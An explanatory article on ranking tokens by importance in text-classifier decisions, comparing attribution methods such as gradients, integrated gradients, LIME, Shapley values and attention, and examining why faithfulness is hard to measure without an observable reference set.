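# Ranking the Tokens Behind a Text Classifier's Decision When the True Basis Cannot Be Observed

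## What is a token ranking, and what would make it faithful?

A text classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or acceptable for an online comment. A token ranking explains one such decision by listing the text's tokens (words or pieces of words) in order of how much each mattered to the class the model chose. The ranking is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model relied on. Many techniques produce such rankings, usually shown as coloured highlights over the text, and the rankings often contradict one another. Choosing between them is hard because nobody can directly observe which tokens a deep neural network used, so researchers measure proxies for faithfulness instead.

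### From tokens to probabilities

Most modern text classifiers are transformers, the kind of neural network also used in chatbots. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer classifies text. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers representing it, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads compute weights α_ij for every position i. These weights add up to one over the positions j, and the heads use them to average vectors computed from those positions. The layer adds the result to the vector at position i and passes the sum through a non-linear function.

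After the last layer, the classifier uses only the vector at one position. In BERT, a 2018 Google model that much of the research in this field builds on, that is the position of a special marker in front of the text. In GPT-2, it is the position of the last token. A final component turns this vector into a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

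The classifier bases its prediction on a vector that blends the whole text, and the probabilities alone don't show which tokens produced them. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines an attribution method's output for a text of n tokens as a list of scores a_1, …, a_n, where a_i is the estimated importance of token i to the prediction. Sorting the tokens from highest to lowest score gives the token ranking, and E_k is the set of its top k tokens. A developer who looks only at the five brightest highlights sees E_5.

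### How the main methods score a token

In the formulas below, x is the sequence of embeddings, x_i is the embedding of token i, and f(x) is the model's logit or probability for the class in question. The gradient ∇_i f(x) is a vector that gives the rate at which f changes as each number in x_i changes.

The simplest score is the size of that gradient:

a_i = ‖∇_i f(x)‖

A token's gradient score measures how strongly the output would react to a small change in the token's embedding. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, borrowed the idea from computer vision and found a case where it misled. Their simple recurrent network, an older type of model that processes words one after another, correctly classed "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradients put all the emphasis on the second clause. The network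 classed that clause alone as positive with high confidence, so the negative verdict must have come from the words with low scores.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, draw a distinction that helps here. Sensitivity is how much a change in the input would change the output. Saliency is the effect that the word in front of the model has on this prediction. Take a linear model that gives some feature a weight of 5. The slope is 5 in every text, including a text where the feature's value is zero and it adds nothing to the score. Multiplying slope by value repairs this, and the same step for embeddings gives the method called gradient times input:

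a_i = ∇_i f(x) · x_i

This estimates how much the token, as it stands, contributes to the output, assuming the model behaves linearly around this text.

Deep networks can break that assumption badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both gradient scores are zero, although x alone has moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline b to the actual input:

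a_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i f(b + t(x − b)) dt

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is correct. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the output for this text and the output for a blank one, so the method divides that difference among the tokens. Someone has to choose the blank, which for text is often a sequence of zero vectors or mask symbols. Software replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points.

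Other methods need no slopes. They alter the text and watch the output. Leave-one-out, which Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied to words in sentiment classifiers, scores a token by the fall in the output when that token alone goes missing:

a_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

For n tokens this takes n + 1 runs of the model. Scores can be negative, as in one review in their data, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", where erasing "revelatory" moved the model towards the correct, negative label. A token can score zero and still have influenced the output, although the usual interpretation, given by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, is that it had no influence. For example, if a model answers "negative" whenever a review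 contains "awful" or "dreadful", and a review contains both, removing either word alone changes nothing. Both words therefore score zero, the same as "the", even though they determined the answer.

Removing tokens in many combinations gets round this. LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes a large number of copies of the text, each with a random subset of words missing, and records the model's output for every copy. It then fits a small linear model g, with one coefficient per word, by minimising

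Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the copies and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients are the scores. They describe the simple weighted sum of words that best imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of this text.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty text one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output rises when token i arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

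a_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over every subset of the other tokens and |S| is its size. "Awful" and "dreadful" now get one half each, because whichever comes first produces the whole change in output. Twenty tokens have more than a million subsets, so software estimates the scores from a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: they sum to the model's output (counted from a base value), they give absent features a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME's usual weighting does not guarantee all three conditions, but Lundberg and Lee derived a different π under which LIME's regression returns the Shapley values exactly.

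A proof of uniqueness does not settle which method is right, because it depends on the conditions chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues chose their own conditions, and they describe a case where integrated gradients and Shapley values give different results. The function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, which is the smaller one and so determines the output. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

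Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values also all run the model on altered text, which may make its output unreliable. An input is in-distribution if it resembles the model's training texts and out-of-distribution if it does not. A film review with half its words missing is unlike any review a person wrote, and the model's output on it may be erratic for that reason alone.

Finally, attention weights require no extra computation, since a transformer already computes the α_ij. They record how much of each position's vector the model mixes in at one point in its computation. For a few years, many researchers treated them as explanations. Then Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that they frequently showed no correlation with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*,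 altered the weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily. Bastings and Filippova add the structural objection that by the time a layer weighs a position, the vector there may already contain information from other tokens. They also point out that if gradients are good enough to judge attention by, one might as well use the gradients instead.

A more basic doubt is whether a single score per token can describe how a transformer uses a text. Leemann and colleagues consider a text that repeats one token. Without position information, a one-layer transformer averages identical vectors, so its output stays the same however many times the token appears. If each token contributed a fixed nonzero weight, the output would change with every repetition. Leemann and colleagues prove that simple transformers cannot represent such additive functions, except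 in trivial cases, and their experiments show the same mismatch in practical language models. They propose two scores per token, one for its independent effect and one for its influence in combination with other tokens. A ranking requires only an order, which is less than an additive model requires, but which token comes first can still depend on what else is in the text.

### One review, four rankings

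*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the methods can disagree about a single sentence. The sentence comes from SST-2, a standard collection of short film-review sentences with sentiment labels, and the classifier is a BERT model. Gradient size ranks the token "eastwood" first, gradient times input and LIME rank it last, and integrated gradients place it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model has learned to associate particular names with a particular label could cite this sentence as evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on which method they used.

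Part of the disagreement may only reflect how the methods treat direction. The size of a gradient is never negative, so a token that strongly affects the output ranks high whether it supports or opposes the predicted class, whereas the other three methods can rank a token at the bottom for opposing it. This doesn't explain why those three also disagree with one another. Bastings and colleagues accept that different definitions of importance will yield different rankings, but they are bothered that most of the methods are presented as having the same aim, to find the features most relevant to the prediction. The sentence itself can't show which methods succeed, so the researchers planted artificial cue words in the training data.

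### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain why it is a mistake to pick the ranking that looks most sensible. They separate faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and they complain that many papers confuse the two.

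Bastings and colleagues cite two studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learned to ignore most of a review whenever it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Suppose that one of these reviews also calls the acting wooden and the plot dull, and that an attribution method highlights "wooden" and "dull". Because the model relied on the rating, this explanation would be unfaithful, even though any reader would find it convincing. A faithful explanation would highlight "3 out of 10", although that would look like a poor reading of the review.

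People therefore cannot judge faithfulness by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing the highlights with words that human annotators marked as important is no better. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call this a common way to quantify plausibility and argue that plausibility is the wrong goal, because the reader of an explanation wants to understand the decision, not be persuaded to accept it.

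Even a measurable benefit to users is little evidence that a ranking is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their own decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

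Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, which means a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would prefer to measure faithfulness by degree, so that a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. Six years later, Sun still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the model's decision process cannot be observed directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

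Some users don't need a faithful ranking. Highlights that help people annotate text faster are useful even if they are wrong about the model. But a developer looking for a spurious cue needs the ranking to be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The ranking is believable because the cue was there to learn, but these counts cannot establish that the model used it. If LIME had highlighted "God" and "belief" instead, the developer would probably have shipped the model.

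A lender that must by law tell applicants why it rejected them has as much at stake, and so do the applicants. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a list of changes to make before reapplying should contain no false positives, meaning that if the applicant acts on the list, the model's output should change. For Jacovi and Goldberg, the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

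## How is faithfulness defined as similarity to the tokens the model used?

Verbal definitions of faithfulness can go in circles. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined an explanation's fidelity, their term for faithfulness, as its "faithfulness degree with regard to the target system". Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, gave the idea a form that one could in principle compute: fidelity is the distance between the explanation a method produces and the real one. For token rankings, the real explanation is the reference set R*(f, x), the tokens that model f relied on when it classified text x. The definition then becomes

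faithfulness = Sim(E_k, R*(f, x))

where E_k is the top k tokens of the ranking, as before, and Sim is a measure of how well two sets match. If the reference is itself an ordering, from the most important token to the least, Sim can be a rank correlation.

The reference depends on the model, not on the task. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, describes a dataset in which features A and B determine the correct label, but C and D are correlated with them. A model trained on this data may use C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that names C and D is then correct, although a comparison with A and B would mark it wrong. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes the same distinction and writes the model's reference as a list g_1, …, g_n, where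 g_i is the true contribution of feature i to the prediction. Sorting this list gives a reference ordering, and keeping only its largest entries gives a reference set.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The text "The awful script and wooden acting ruined a dull film" has ten words, each treated as one token. Suppose the classifier called it negative because of "awful", "wooden" and "dull", so R* contains tokens 2, 5 and 9. Ranking A starts with "awful", "wooden" and "ruined" (tokens 2, 5 and 7) and has "dull" sixth. Its top three tokens include two hits and one false alarm, and miss "dull". Ranking B starts with "awful", "ruined", "script", "wooden" and "dull", in that order.

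In the table, h is the number of tokens that E_k and R* share, r is the size of R*, and k is 3 for the first three measures. The last row assumes that the attribution scores fall evenly from 10 for the first token to 1 for the last.

| Measure | Formula | Ranking A | Ranking B | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | h / k | 2/3 | 1/3 | False alarms |
| Recall at k | h / r | 2/3 | 1/3 | Missed tokens |
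| Jaccard overlap | h / (k + r − h) | 1/2 | 1/5 | Both |
| Covering depth (lower is better) | smallest k at which h = r | 6 | 5 | A reference token far down the ranking |
| Attribution share | absolute scores on R* / all absolute scores | 0.44 | 0.42 | Score given to tokens outside R* |

Ranking A has better precision and ranking B has better covering depth, so which ranking is more faithful depends on the choice of Sim, even when the reference is known. Bastings and colleagues use both measures. Precision measures how many of the important tokens appear at the top. Covering depth, which they average over texts and call mean rank, measures how far down a developer must read to find them all. This matters when the model's cue is a phrase such as "3 out of 10", because finding only the "3" is not much help.

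Precision and recall are equal here because k and r are both 3. Bastings and colleagues can set k equal to r because they plant the cue themselves and know its size. With an ordinary text, someone has to guess k. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a small k may miss important features, while a large one may mix them with many irrelevant ones. At k = 6, ranking A has perfect recall, but its precision falls to 1/2. At k = 10, every possible ranking has perfect recall. Zhou and colleagues report precision alongside recall because a method could reach full recall by selecting everything.

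Which error matters more depends on the user. A rejected loan applicant needs a list without false alarms, but Subhash and colleagues describe a scientist, studying a model that predicts protein interactions, who would rather have false alarms than missed features. The scientist can use expert knowledge to discard irrelevant features, but missing a relevant one might mean missing a discovery. Recall is therefore the better measure for this user.

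Interpreting the scores also requires a baseline. A random ranking of the ten tokens has an expected precision of 0.3 and an expected covering depth of 8.25, so ranking A's precision of 2/3 and covering depth of 6 are better than chance, but not by a huge margin. In a 200-token review with three reference tokens, the expected values for a random ranking would be 0.015 and about 151, so a precision of 2/3 would be far better than chance.

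Attribution share uses the scores themselves, so it can change when the ranking does not. If ranking A's method doubled its score for "awful", the share would rise from 0.44 to 0.52 without changing any token's rank. A method could get a perfect share by giving all its score to "awful" and none to "wooden" or "dull". The measure is therefore good at detecting score given to tokens the model did not use, but poor at detecting used tokens that the method missed. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes summing the attribution on known important features as a particularly common measure in its catalogue of evaluation methods.

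If the reference is a complete ordering, the usual choices are two rank correlations. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference d_i between token i's positions in the two orderings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's coefficient is (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of token pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Both Kendall's coefficient and Spearman's ρ run from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Neither gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, which is the part people read. With ten tokens, swapping either the first two or the last two lowers ρ from 1 to 0.988. A 200-token review contains 19,900 pairs, and if only three tokens matter much, 97% of those pairs compare two tokens that hardly matter.

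### A model whose weights supply the reference

For some simple models, anyone can compute the reference. A logistic regression on word counts produces its logit as a weighted sum,

f(x) = w_0 + Σ_j w_j c_j

where c_j is the number of times word j occurs in the text and w_j is the weight the model has learned for it. Suppose that the weights towards "negative" are 3 for "awful", 1.5 for "wooden", 1 for "dull" and 0 for the other seven words in the example. Each word adds its weight to the logit whatever the rest of the text contains. The contributions are therefore 3, 1.5 and 1, and R* is tokens 2, 5 and 9.

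In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations are less accurate for some groups of people than others. They needed one measure for models with a weight vector ω and another for neural networks. For the former, they defined "ground truth fidelity" as the fraction of the explanation's top k features that are also among the k features with the largest weights in ω. This is precision at k. They set k to 5 and computed this fidelity for logistic regressions trained on tabular data about credit applicants, students and criminal defendants.

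Dai and colleagues' neural networks had no such weight vector, so they used "prediction gap fidelity", the average change in the predicted probability when small random noise disturbs every feature outside the top k. A small gap counts as good. Unlike the earlier measure, this one doesn't compare the explanation with a reference. They found larger gaps for their neural networks than for their logistic regressions and took this as a sign of worse fidelity. That doesn't quite follow, because a network that relies on more than five features can show a large gap even when the explanation names the right five.

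Even for a linear model, evaluators must choose a reference. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that using the raw weights gives every input the same reference. With text, the five words with the largest weights in the whole vocabulary may not occur in a given review, and then every ranking of that review's tokens would score zero. Multiplying each weight by the word's count in the text, the same step that leads from sensitivity to saliency, solves this problem.

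The choice also favours some attribution methods over others. The gradient of a logistic regression's probability is its weight vector times a positive number, so a plain gradient always matches a reference made of raw weights. Integrated gradients and Shapley values multiply each weight by the feature's distance from a baseline, so they can score poorly simply because they measure a different quantity. Consistent with this, when Dai and colleagues compared ground truth fidelity between groups, the p-value for plain gradients was 1.0 on all three datasets, as expected for a score that never varies. The only two significant differences, out of 18 tests, were for Shapley values and integrated gradients on the credit data.

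Rawal and colleagues also object that measures based on order do not account for how much each feature matters. A model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.98 both rank the first feature higher, so a given explanation gets the same score for both, even though the second feature is almost irrelevant in one model and almost as important as the first in the other. Rankings do omit this information, but that is hardly a reason to reject the measures when the user sees only a ranking.

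A bigger limitation is that linear models are too easy a test for comparing attribution methods. On the logit of the word-count model, with the empty text as the baseline, gradient times input, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give "awful" 3, "wooden" 1.5, "dull" 1 and everything else 0. Their scores differ when words interact or the function is curved. Both happen in a deep network, which has no fixed weight for each word to serve as a reference.

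### The condition a proxy must meet

Without R*, researchers replace Sim with a proxy P, a number they can compute from the model's behaviour. P doesn't have to equal Sim, but it does have to put explanations in the same order. For any two explanations E and E′ of the same prediction,

P(E) > P(E′) exactly when Sim(E, R*) > Sim(E′, R*)

A proxy that met this condition would let a developer choose the more faithful of two rankings without knowing how faithful either one is.

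Even in the word-count model, a natural proxy can fail this condition. Let P be the fall in the logit from deleting the selected tokens. Deleting "awful", "script" and "film" lowers the logit by 3, and deleting "wooden", "dull" and "film" lowers it by 2.5, so P ranks the first selection higher. But the first selection has a precision of 1/3 and the second has 2/3. The rankings differ because precision counts every reference token equally, while P weights each by its contribution. They would agree if Sim were the selected tokens' share of the total contribution. Whether a proxy is valid therefore depends on how Sim is defined.

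A proxy can put two methods in the right order on every text and still put their averages in the wrong order. Suppose method A has a similarity of 0.9 and method B 0.3 on one review, and A has 0.4 and B 0.6 on another. A is better on average, with 0.65 against 0.45. A proxy could give A and B scores of 0.12 and 0.10 on the first review and 0.20 and 0.60 on the second. The order is right on both reviews, but B now has the higher average, with 0.35 against 0.16.

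In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two measures rank-non-equivalent if they rank two explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. They prove that any two of three popular measures (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity) are rank-non-equivalent. So for any one choice of Sim, at most one of the three can always meet the condition.

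Their own explanation is that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. Highlighting a set of tokens could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the highlights don't show which. In the earlier example of a review with both "awful" and "dreadful", either word is enough for a negative verdict, so the model could reach that verdict without the other. On this view, R* is not fully defined until someone specifies what "relied on" means.

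Even if everyone agreed on a meaning, checking that a proxy orders explanations correctly would require knowing their true order. Finding that order means computing Sim, which requires R*. Anyone who had R* could measure faithfulness directly and would not need the proxy. Researchers without R* do need the proxy, but they cannot check the condition directly.

Researchers can test proxies on models they understand. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover trained decision trees to predict a number calculated from how many circles, squares and crosses an image contains. A tree predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels, so the path it takes shows which pixels mattered. The researchers used four proxies to score these true explanations. On simple shapes against a black background, three of the proxies averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect result. With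 textured backgrounds, the first two fell to 0.30 and 0.49. The researchers conclude that the proxies are too unreliable for real use.

The experiment shows that nobody should read these scores as absolute grades, but it does not test whether a proxy ranks explanations correctly, because each image had only one explanation. A proxy that gave the true explanation 0.22 and every false one less would still meet the condition. Even a proxy that passed a proper test of ranking on trees or linear models might fail on a deep network, where a word's effect can depend on all the other words.

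One solution is to define faithfulness without reference to the tokens the model used, since they can't be observed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict, within a set tolerance, how the output changes under a chosen family of changes to the input, provided that training prepared the model for such changes. Anyone can check this by making the changes. But the result holds only for that family of changes, so the same ranking could be faithful for deleting words but not for replacing them.

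## Why can the reference set not be read off a trained network?

The developer of a trained classifier can print every weight and every number the model computes to make a prediction. For a word-count model, this is enough to find R*, because each word adds its own weight to the logit. But in a transformer, no single number gives a word's contribution to the output. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, treats the full record of a network's internal values as incomprehensible and tests the models' behaviour instead.

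### What the numbers leave out

One reason is that the network mixes information between token positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated how much of each token remains in the vector at its own position. After the first layer the median share was 30.6%, with the rest coming from other positions. The original token was usually still the largest single contributor and could often still be identified from the vector, but the mixing was strong from the third layer on. A large weight on the seventh position late in the network is therefore not a weight on the seventh token. The 30.6% figure itself comes from an attribution method, so it deserves some caution.

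Even a perfect record of where each token's information went would not show how the tokens' effects combine. In "not superb", the word "superb" pushes the verdict towards negative, but without "not" it would push it towards positive, so it has no single effect for a highlight to show. People who treat a heat map as an explanation assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report but do not endorse.

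The weights also do not specify what it means to remove a word. To say that a model relied on "superb" is to compare its output with what the output would have been without "superb", but the word's place could be left empty, filled with a mask symbol, or filled with a word from another review. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes choices of this kind, and that users rarely see them.

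The choice of reference set can decide which words get credit. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to any review that contains "Kane" and 0.1 to all others. A tenth of the reviews contain "Citizen Kane", and neither word ever appears without the other, so the average output is 0.18. One way to compute Shapley values for the two words is to replace a missing word with text drawn at random from other reviews, regardless of which word remains. "Kane" then gets 0.72 and "Citizen" gets 0. Another way is to average the model's output over real reviews that contain the remaining word. Every review with "Citizen" also has "Kane", so "Citizen" alone yields 0.9, and the two words get 0.36 each.

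The first answer seems to describe the model better, since the model never uses "Citizen". But computing it requires running the model on reviews that contain one word without the other, and no such reviews exist. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when features occur independently, and words in a sentence do not.

### Two classifiers with nothing to hide

It would be natural to blame all this on the size of the network. Two tiny classifiers show that size is only part of the problem. Each responds to just two words, and four outputs describe it completely:

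| Words in the review | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" and "excellent" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "superb" only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "excellent" only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When a review contains both words, leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 in the OR model, as with "awful" and "dreadful" earlier, and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the AND model. Together the two words raise the output by 0.8 in both models, but their leave-one-out scores add up to 0 in the OR model and to 1.6, twice the actual rise, in the AND model.

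A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the words are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the OR model, the first word added raises the output by 0.8 and the second adds nothing. In the AND model, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output by 0.8. Each word comes first in half the orders, so its value is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4 in both models. The two values add up to 0.8, but they are the same for both models even though the models behave quite differently.

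Neither method has made a mistake. In fact the gap between them is informative: leave-one-out scores below the Shapley values indicate that the words can replace each other, and scores above them indicate that the words need each other. Neither set of scores settles what R* is, though. That depends on what "relied on" means:

| A token is in R* if ... | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| removing it alone changes the verdict | no tokens | both words |
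| it belongs to the smallest set that is enough for the verdict | "superb" or "excellent" | both words |
| its Shapley value is above zero | both words | both words |

Every definition gives the same set for the AND model. In the OR model, a ranking that puts "superb" first can have a precision at 1 anywhere from zero to one, depending on which row's definition is used and, in the second row, on which of two equally good sets the evaluator picks.

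Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, avoid that arbitrary pick by looking for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of features that are enough for the same decision when everything else is missing. The search, as described in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), collects sets that do not overlap until the remaining input no longer produces the decision. It would return two sets of one word each for the OR model and one set of two words for the AND model, a difference that does not appear in the Shapley values. But combining the sets into one ranking would lose that difference again.

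Perhaps the source code could show which words the model used in the OR case. Suppose the model is a program that reads from left to right and stops at the first word of praise. In a review that says "superb, simply excellent", it never reaches "excellent", so it uses only "superb". A second program counts the words of praise and answers 0.9 if there is at least one, so it uses both. The two programs give the same output on every possible text, so no experiment on their outputs can tell them apart.

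Some attribution methods rule out this distinction by design. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance" among the standard axioms, which requires that models computing the same function receive the same attributions. Jacovi and Goldberg found a similar assumption behind much of the work on faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, the two programs must have relied on the same words. Anyone who rejects it needs a way to inspect the mechanism, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel and has no line of code at which it stops reading the input.

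### Asking people, or the task

Without R*, researchers often compare rankings with a substitute, such as human rationales, which are the words annotators marked to justify a label. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) scores explanations partly by their overlap with human rationales, but acknowledges that these may not match the network's reasoning. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) presents the tokens with the highest attention as the model's own rationale and compares them with the tokens that at least half of the annotators marked.

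A rationale shows what a person would use, and people differ. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It was 0.84 for film reviews, 0.64 for judgements of grammar and 0.46 for hate speech. The first two figures may overstate agreement, because the annotators were checking rationales that a language model had already proposed. Even an alpha of 1 would show only that people read the text alike.

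*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that the patterns a classifier learns need not match a human view of the task, and that comparing them with human rationales can help expose crude ones. But this requires already knowing which tokens the model used. If a ranking and a rationale differ, either the model used the wrong words or the ranking is wrong about the model, and the overlap score is the same in both cases. Jacovi and Goldberg add the case of wrong predictions. When a classifier calls a glowing review negative, the annotators' rationale supports the positive label, so it doesn't explain why the model chose the negative one.

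An evaluation can depend on human taste even without annotators. The inventors of SmoothGrad, a method for images, presented it as an improvement on plain gradients because its maps were less noisy and easier to read. Zhou and colleagues object that it is not clear that the maps should be smooth.

In some tasks, which tokens are correct is not a matter of taste. If a program has a security flaw, for example, a programmer can point to the line that causes it. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, examined what several code classifiers used to find such flaws. In one example, a transformer called LineVul correctly flagged a function that reserves memory and never releases it. The ten lines that an attribution tool scored highest included the function's opening line, an "if" statement and lines containing "ERROR",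 but not the line that reserves the memory.

That ranking fails when judged by the correct line, but it may still be faithful, because LineVul may have learned that code with a lot of error handling tends to be flawed. Across the test programs, the word "error" was on average 2.79 times as frequent in the highlighted lines as in the functions as a whole. This evidence also comes from unverified attribution tools.

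Steenhoek and colleagues have stronger evidence that does not depend on attribution. Transformers accept inputs only up to a fixed length, and in some long functions the part containing the cause of the flaw was cut off. The models still classified functions well. Where the cause was cut off, the correct tokens were certainly not in R*, since the model never received them.

Conversely, a model can receive a useful token and not use it. Zhou and colleagues imagine X-ray images from two hospitals, one of which treats mostly cancer patients and stamps its images with the time. A model could learn to use the timestamp, or it could rely only on signs of disease, as a doctor would. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that nothing in standard machine-learning theory guarantees that a trained model will use every informative feature.

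### Asking another method: the dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace tested attention against a reference taken from the model itself, which might seem safer than one taken from people or the task. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a layer of attention on top. On IMDB film reviews, the mean Kendall correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, and between attention and leave-one-out about 0.3. In a simpler model, which processes each word separately before averaging, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. They suspected that the correlation was lower in the BiLSTM because it mixes information from different words.

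For the second part, they changed only the attention weights of a trained model. In one negative review, the model had put much of its attention on "waste". They found that concentrating the attention on words such as "was" instead left the output unchanged at 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible, and that highlighting "waste" was therefore misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. An average IMDB review in their data has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many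 weightings give the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. The OR model supports this, since it could output 0.9 with all its attention on either "superb" or "excellent", and highlighting either word would give a true but incomplete explanation. Jain and Wallace had already allowed that a prediction might have several plausible explanations, but they maintained that the model should then highlight all of them.

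To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. They partly succeeded. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. They then gave attention weights to a small network that processes each word without its context. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to differ. On hospital records of anaemia patients, however, the original and altered weights did equally well.

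The original weights usually pick out words that are informative about the label, but this does not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, also object that a model trained to have unusual attention is a different model from the one in question. They think the experiment works as a criticism of the swapped weights but does not measure faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

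The correlations, which both sides had accepted, were also weak evidence. Jain and Wallace had warned that gradients and leave-one-out were not "ground truth". Madsen and colleagues conclude that, since nobody has shown the comparison methods to be faithful, neither a correlation with them nor the lack of one is informative about faithfulness.

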